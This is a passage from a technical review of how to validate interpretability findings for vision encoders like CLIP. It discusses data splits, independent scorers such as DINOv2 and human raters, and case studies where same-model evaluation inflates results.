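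Splits can also fail because of simple coding mistakes. Chen found that delphi, a widely available program for scoring explanations, used the same random seed to choose the examples for writing explanations and the examples for testing them. As a result, the model that wrote the explanations had already been given 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

Liu and colleagues used a split to test a variant of their method that silences a head only when its output is unusually strong. They chose the threshold on half of the edited photographs and tested it on the other half, where accuracy with the heads chosen by clarity still rose by 14.4 to 21.3 points. The gain therefore isn't due to a threshold that happened to fit the photographs used to choose it. But the same image editor added the text in both halves, so the split can't show whether the method depends on the editor's style. Checking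 that requires real photographs, and the researchers also tested some of objects with sticky notes. On one set of 110, accuracy rose by 4.5 to 20.9 points.

A split can expose some systematic errors if the halves differ in the property that might be mistaken for the concept. For example, a researcher could select stripe features on photographs of animals and test them on shirts and barcodes that people have labeled as striped or not. Features that actually represent African animals should then have little effect on how well CLIP identifies the striped objects.

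## Measuring with something other than the encoder under study

If researchers use CLIP to identify striped images, they can mistake a feature that responds to African animals for a stripe feature. To catch this error, they need a measure that is unlikely to reproduce it. A measure is independent if its errors have no known common source with those of the encoder that defined the concept, so independence depends on the study. DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, is largely independent of CLIP, but in a study of a model that contains DINOv2, a DINOv2 score would be a same-encoder measure.

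### What a scorer can share with the concept source

The scorer can share the concept source's errors for several reasons. If the two have the same weights, they make all the same errors. If they learned from similar captions, both may have learned that stripes go with zebras. The same training objective can lead both to ignore the same details. If they choose names from the same vocabulary, they will lack the same words. And a scorer trained on labels that CLIP produced will learn CLIP's mistakes.

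The table assumes that CLIP supplied the concepts and runs roughly from the least independent scorer to the most.

| Scorer | What it still shares with CLIP | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP itself | Everything | Any error in what CLIP's concept vector represents |
| Another CLIP-type model | Training objective, similar captions, usually the word list | Associations that such captions teach every model |
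| Probe on CLIP's activations, trained on outside labels | Weights, but not labels | Whether CLIP uses the information |
| DINOv2 | Similar photographs | Whether a name is right, since it has no text |
| Detector or segmenter trained on human annotations | Similar photographs, some class names | Anything outside its classes |
| Human raters | The ordinary meaning of the words | What the network does with the feature |
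| CLIP's behaviour on a task with known answers | CLIP gives the answers, but people decide which are right | Why an answer changed |

The ranking of these measures can change from study to study. A probe trained on CLIP's activations depends on the network under study, but because people labeled which photographs are striped, it can reveal a wrong concept that a check with another CLIP-type model would miss.

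The choice of scorer depends on what the experiment produces. If a researcher zeroes features inside CLIP, the result is an altered CLIP vector, which neither DINOv2 nor a person can interpret. The researcher can instead give other scorers the photographs that activate the features, or have CLIP perform a task with known answers. Steering an image generator produces a picture, which almost any scorer can judge.

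A probe would be practical in the stripe study. Suppose people label 1,000 photographs of animals, shirts and signs as striped or plain, and a probe learns to predict the labels from CLIP's image vectors with 90% accuracy on new photographs. The researcher then sets the twenty features to zero. If accuracy falls to 70% on the animals but stays at 90% on the shirts and signs, the features probably have more to do with animals than with stripes. CLIP's average "striped" score on photographs of zebras would have fallen whether the features had more to do with animals or with stripes.

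### The same images in two spaces

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the encoder's errors from everything else that affects a score. Their method uses low clarity scores to identify attention heads that respond to writing, because the top images for such heads lie far apart in CLIP's space. The experiment tested whether the method still works when all the images used for scoring contain added text.

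The researchers prepared six versions of a collection of 2,500 images. They left one version unchanged and made a different addition to the images in each of the other five: the same word on every image, words from a set of five, words from a set of 100, scrambled letter shapes, or a pattern without text. For each version, they ranked the heads in CLIP's late layers by clarity. They computed clarity twice from the same top images, once with CLIP's vectors and once with DINOv2's.

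To find out which heads mattered, they silenced the heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy CLIP regained at naming objects in separate images with misleading text. The table gives the rank correlation between this gain and the clarity ranking. A value of 1 would mean that clarity ranks the heads in the same order as the gain does, and 0 that clarity does not help predict that order.

| Text added to the images | ViT-B/16, CLIP space | ViT-B/16, DINOv2 space | ViT-H/14, CLIP space | ViT-H/14, DINOv2 space |
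|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| One word | 0.479 | 0.590 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Five words | 0.166 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.284 |
| 100 words | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.401 | 0.313 |
| Pattern without text | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.251 | 0.177 |

With five words, the correlation for clarity measured in CLIP's space becomes weak for ViT-B/16 and indistinguishable from zero for ViT-H/14 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.06). In DINOv2's space, the correlation stays clearly above zero in every condition. Each pair of columns uses the same sets of images, so the images still contained the information, and the failure came from measuring their similarity with CLIP.

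The researchers also found that the text features looked clear, and their heads no longer stood out, because CLIP places images with the same word close together. Even with 100 words in use, many text features had top images that shared a word. In one late layer of ViT-B/16, a single word appeared on at least half of the top ten images for 69% of the text features. The more a feature's top images repeated one word, the higher its clarity in CLIP's space, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.90.

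Five words did more damage than one, perhaps because printing the same word on every image raises the clarity of all features similarly. With five words, the top images of a text feature can all have the same word, while those of a zebra feature have a mixture. DINOv2 could in principle make a similar error, since a printed word looks much the same each time, but these results show no sign of it.

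DINOv2's ranking was better than CLIP's in seven of the twelve comparisons, all of them on images with added words or scrambled letters. CLIP's ranking was better for both models on images without additions, and it was also better with the pattern that contained no text, so DINOv2 isn't better in general. Some of the differences may be noise, because ViT-B/16 has only a few dozen late heads, but the fall from 0.611 to 0.166 is too large to dismiss easily.

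Liu and colleagues don't consider this a realistic attack, because the model's owner chooses the images for scoring. But a researcher could accidentally collect stock photographs with the same few watermarks, and the CLIP scores would not reveal the problem. Computing the scores in both spaces takes little work and can detect it. Liu and colleagues still needed a third measure to decide which space was right, the accuracy that CLIP recovered on images with known contents.

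### Seven scorers from one family

A more common check is to replace one CLIP-type scorer with another. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) did this with seven scorers in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They started from an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on a layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. They scored each feature on interpretability and on how well it steered a language model that accepts images, then kept the 30,000 with the best combined scores. They added about 2,200 new features and trained each to follow the scores that a smaller model, CLIP ViT-B/16, gave to one named concept.

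The result, called a CB-SAE, is supposed to be more interpretable than the original. The researchers measured interpretability with CLIP-Dissect, scoring each feature by how strongly it matched its best-fitting word. The last column in the table is the ratio of the other two.

| Model used in CLIP-Dissect | Original SAE | CB-SAE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.198 | 0.307 | 55% |
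| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.154 | 0.244 | 58% |
| SigLIP | 0.189 | 0.289 | 53% |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | 0.188 | 0.290 | 54% |
| SigLIP 2, smaller version | 0.176 | 0.272 | 55% |
| Data Filtering Networks | 0.220 | 0.347 | 58% |
| Perception Encoder | 0.207 | 0.312 | 51% |

ViT-B/16 supplied the training labels for the new features, and ViT-L/14 is the encoder under study. The increase is about as large when measured with the other five CLIP-type models, so it can't depend on a peculiarity of either ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14. This supports Kulkarni and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of CLIP-type model does not affect their evaluation. But all seven models learned to match images with text, so the table can't rule out an error that this kind of training produces in all of them.

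Separating the old features from the new also makes the agreement less impressive. With ViT-L/14 as the scorer, the average was 0.154 for the whole SAE, 0.238 for the features that the researchers kept, and 0.244 for the CB-SAE. Dropping the lowest-scoring features, which would raise any average, therefore accounts for 0.084 of the 0.090 gain. The consistency across scorers mainly suggests that features that match some word well under one CLIP-type model tend to do so under the others.

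However, CLIP-Dissect picks the best-fitting word separately for each scorer, so one feature could be "striped" under CLIP, "zebra" under SigLIP and "savannah" under SigLIP 2, with a high score each time. Counting how often the seven scorers give a feature the same name would be more informative than comparing average scores, although the shared names could still be wrong.

The study's steering tests use scorers other than CLIP. In one test, the researchers steered UnCLIP, an image generator that works from CLIP's image vectors, and used DINOv2 to compare each steered picture with the sixteen images that most activate the feature. They chose DINOv2 because steering sometimes produces noisy pictures, which image-text comparisons handle badly. The average similarity rose from 0.642 to 0.659 with one steering method and from 0.654 to 0.664 with another, an average gain of 2.1%.

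The gains of over 50% on CLIP-Dissect and 2% on the DINOv2 test aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that the gain shrinks outside the CLIP family. CLIP-Dissect measures how well a feature matches a word, while the DINOv2 test measures whether a feature produces pictures like those that activate it. The percentages also depend on where each scale starts. If unrelated pictures have a similarity of 0.60 in DINOv2's space, the rise from 0.642 to 0.659 increases the margin above that baseline by 40%, but if they have a similarity of 0.20, the increase is only 4%. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much steering improved.

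### Evaluators at a distance from the training loop

The most systematic treatment of this problem comes from outside interpretability. *Closing the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LEDGER, a system that sharpens satellite images by combining a coarse colour image with a sharper black-and-white one. LEDGER uses SigLIP 2 to list the concepts in the input, such as a beach road or a parking lot, and then to check for them in the sharpened image. During training, it adjusts the generator to recover any that are missing.

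SigLIP 2 both defines the concepts and scores the result, so the generator could learn to raise that score without improving the image. The researchers therefore don't count any score from SigLIP 2 as evidence. They classify outside evaluators by how far their networks and the concepts they score are from those used in training. Four other CLIP-type models were not used in training, but the paper calls them "held out, not independent" because they belong to the same family as SigLIP 2.

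The table shows LEDGER's gains over the strongest competing system when each evaluator searches the images for a concept. The gains are in mean average precision, which is 1 when every search lists all the relevant images first.

| Evaluator | Trained with language | Concepts in LEDGER's vocabulary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Yes | Yes | 0.070 |
| RemoteCLIP | Yes | Yes | 0.087 |
| GeoRSCLIP | Yes | Yes | 0.094 |
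| ConvNeXt-B | No | Yes | 0.076 |
| Scale-MAE | No | Yes | 0.077 |
| OpenCLIP | Yes | No | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | No | 0.04 |

Switching to networks trained without language hardly changes the gain, but switching to concepts outside the vocabulary roughly halves it. In this study, a shared vocabulary seems to have inflated the results more than a shared type of training did. The outside concepts come from another benchmark, though, and may simply be harder. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a change of encoder as sufficient. An interpretability study that tests CLIP's concept names with DINOv2 but keeps the same list of concepts may have addressed only the smaller source of inflation.

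Dong and colleagues also used evaluators designed for other tasks. Object detectors found more of the objects that people had outlined in the images, and one detector's mean average precision rose from 33.9 to 38.4 out of 100. Programs trained to outline small buildings in the satellite company's own sharpened images scored 0.56 on LEDGER's images and 0.52 on the company's. The human outlines also let the researchers count objects that a system had invented, which a measure of how many real concepts survive would miss. LEDGER's rate of invented objects was about the same as an ordinary network's (0.066 against 0.068), while the rate for a system based on a powerful image generator was three times as high.

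In one deliberately circular test, the researchers adjusted an image's pixels solely to raise its SigLIP 2 score. When measured with SigLIP 2, the image contained 97% of the required concepts. A DINOv2 probe trained on outside labels detected only 41%, less than the 55% that the same kind of probe detected in the output of a plain network that had never used SigLIP 2.

This failure also showed up on a held-out encoder, a version of CLIP that the researchers used only for monitoring. Its figure was 51 percentage points below SigLIP 2's, compared with 4 to 6 points in normal training. Pixel patterns that exploit one set of weights tend not to work on another, even within the same family of models. Another CLIP-type model is therefore a good check for this kind of overfitting, but not for associations that both models learned from captions. The same overfitting might arise when a researcher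 tries thousands of steering directions and keeps those with the best CLIP scores.

Other kinds of evaluator also give inflated results when they are close to the training signal. When the researchers trained their network with a detector instead of SigLIP 2, it achieved 90% of LEDGER's gain on small objects in the detector's own benchmark, but only 63% on real scenes. Detectors don't share CLIP's errors, but a detector used in training no longer provides an independent measurement.

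### How far the errors of two models agree

A second scorer adds evidence to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. The correlation between their scores can't show how much their mistakes differ, because it rises with shared errors as well as with accuracy, as the earlier calculation showed. A researcher has to compare the scorers on images with known answers.

Suppose two scorers each misjudge 20% of a set of photographs as striped or plain. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4% of the photographs, and when they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time. If both are wrong on 12%, their agreed answers are wrong about 14% of the time, not much better than one scorer's 20%. A few hundred labelled photographs are enough for a rough estimate of this overlap, which can't be estimated from unlabelled photographs alone, however many there are.

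*Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation* (Tamim, Alim and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that CLIP and DINOv2 make different mistakes. The system it describes classifies images with CLIP and stores some of them with their predicted labels. For each new image, it retrieves similar stored images and uses their labels to correct CLIP's initial prediction. The researchers kept the stored images and labels fixed and changed only the encoder used to measure similarity.

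On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, retrieving with CLIP's own vectors improved accuracy by at most 0.44 percentage points, while retrieving with the large version of DINOv2 improved it by 19.7 points. A likely explanation is that when CLIP misclassifies an image, the image's neighbours in CLIP's space often have the same wrong label. In DINOv2's space, the neighbours more often belong to the right class, and CLIP has labelled enough of them correctly for the right label to outvote the wrong one.

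Training without captions isn't enough, though. MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, also trains without them, and retrieving with its vectors improved accuracy by only 0.03 points. Its errors may well differ from CLIP's, but similarity between its vectors is a poor guide to what an image shows. The best encoder also varied, with four different ones coming first across five image collections. A researcher who wants an independent scorer therefore has to show that it is good at the particular judgment, as well as different from CLIP.

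Two measures that agree on one set of cases may also disagree on another. Dong and colleagues compared a standard measure of image quality with the share of a scene's concepts that their DINOv2 probe could find. Among twelve systems trained mainly to reproduce pixels, the two measures ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. Among six that used a vision-language model, the correlation was 0.03. Validating the quality measure against the probe on the first group would therefore not have justified relying on it for the second. Likewise, a clarity score validated against human judgments of object features could fail on features for text or texture.

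Low agreement can be just as hard to interpret. Kulkarni and colleagues compared how well 1,329 concepts steered a language model with how well they steered UnCLIP, and found a correlation of 0.06. They suggest that steerability depends largely on the model being steered. But the two experiments also used different layers of CLIP and different scorers, one for words and one for pictures, so the scorers could explain some of the disagreement.

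### Finding names for an encoder without text

DINOv2 can measure whether two images are alike, but not whether either is striped. To use it to check whether a concept's name fits, a researcher needs labels from another source, and the easiest source is CLIP. Using CLIP's labels gives up much of the independence that was the reason for using DINOv2.

The labels in Tamim and colleagues' memory are CLIP's guesses, so DINOv2 can correct only the mistakes that CLIP makes on some images of a class but not others. If CLIP labelled every ferret a weasel, every ferret in the memory would have the wrong label, and using DINOv2 to retrieve more of them would only reinforce the error. This doesn't undermine the paper's results, which the researchers scored against true labels. But if someone used a classifier built on this memory to check CLIP's concepts, it would tend to confirm CLIP's consistent errors.

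The choice of encoder can introduce a subtler dependence. Tamim and colleagues propose choosing an encoder without true labels, by measuring how often CLIP gives an image and its ten nearest neighbours the same label. This works well for improving accuracy. It achieved 90% of the gain possible from choosing with true labels on ImageNet-A, and 98% on another collection. But it would be a questionable way to choose an encoder for checking CLIP, because it favours the one whose neighbourhoods agree best with CLIP's labels.

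One can also use DINOv2 for a question that needs no names. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. They built their network so that a concept's activation divides exactly among the pixels that caused it. For each image I, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution, and get a vector E(I). The concept's consistency is

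the sum of S(I) · S(J) · cos(E(I), E(J)) over all pairs of different images I and J

where S(I) is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from image I. The researchers then subtract the consistency of an imaginary concept whose pixels are random. This supplies the baseline missing from the comparison of UnCLIP's pictures, and it prevents a concept from scoring well merely because all its images belong to one class.

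Weighting the pixels should help especially with stripes. If a feature responds to the stripes on a zebra, a shirt and a barcode, the clarity score compares pictures or crops that may contain much else, while the pixel-weighted score concentrates on the striped areas. DINOv2 may still represent a striped flank as part of an animal and a striped sleeve as part of a shirt, so the feature could score too low. A high score also wouldn't show whether the right name is "striped", "black and white" or "high contrast".

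### The limits of labels, people and other judges

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose DINOv2 because they found human annotations too narrow. An earlier way to measure consistency was to check whether a concept's active region matches a part that people have outlined. In the paper's examples, the network had a concept for a ship's mast, which nobody had outlined, and another for the blaze on a dog's face, which is smaller than any of the outlined parts. An annotation-based evaluation would have penalised both, although a person can recognise either at a glance. The researchers report that their score agrees with how interpretable users find the concepts.

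Their argument applies to evaluations that treat a list of parts as complete. It applies less strongly when a researcher claims that a particular feature represents stripes, because people can deliberately label stripes. Missing annotations are therefore much more of a problem for discovering concepts than for testing a concept that already has a name.

Human judgments vary in reliability. The annotators who labelled the satellite scenes for Dong and colleagues agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Five raters made blind comparisons of 300 pairs of images. For small objects, they preferred LEDGER to a strong competitor in 68% of the pairs, but when asked which image looked more natural, they chose LEDGER 52% of the time and agreed poorly with one another. In an interpretability study, raters will probably answer "Is this shirt striped?" more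 reliably than "Is this feature interpretable?"

An outside judge also needs a rule for what counts as a match, and a lenient rule can undo the benefit of independence. When Kulkarni and colleagues steered a language model with a feature named "heel", the model answered "foot". With a feature named "colorful exterior", it answered "interior". The researchers score such answers by the similarity between the two phrases in a separate text encoder. Such encoders tend to give related words high similarity, even when they are opposites, so "interior" could score fairly high. A human or language model judge would also have to decide whether "foot" matches "heel". If the concept is stripes, a judge who accepts "zebra" misses the very confusion the study needed to detect. It helps to fix the rule before looking at the answers and to include near misses such as "zebra" and "savannah" among the test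 cases.

Even a strict and independent judge depends on the source of the feature names it scores against. In that steering test, the names came from CLIP-Dissect, so a high score meant that the language model's answer matched CLIP's label. If CLIP had named a feature that responds to grassland "zebra", and steering made the model answer "zebra", the text encoder would have produced a perfect score. The language model receives its images through CLIP's encoder, which makes such a coincidence more likely.

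Outside measures also take more work to collect, so their datasets tend to be small. When Liu and colleagues tested their head selection on five CLIP models and four sets of images with misleading text, 19 of the 20 improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The exception came from a set of only 110 photographs of objects with handwritten notes. At an accuracy near 55%, the standard error for that set is almost five percentage points, so the test can easily miss a real improvement of several points. A same-encoder score computed on 50,000 images would have much less sampling noise, but it would still contain the encoder's systematic error.
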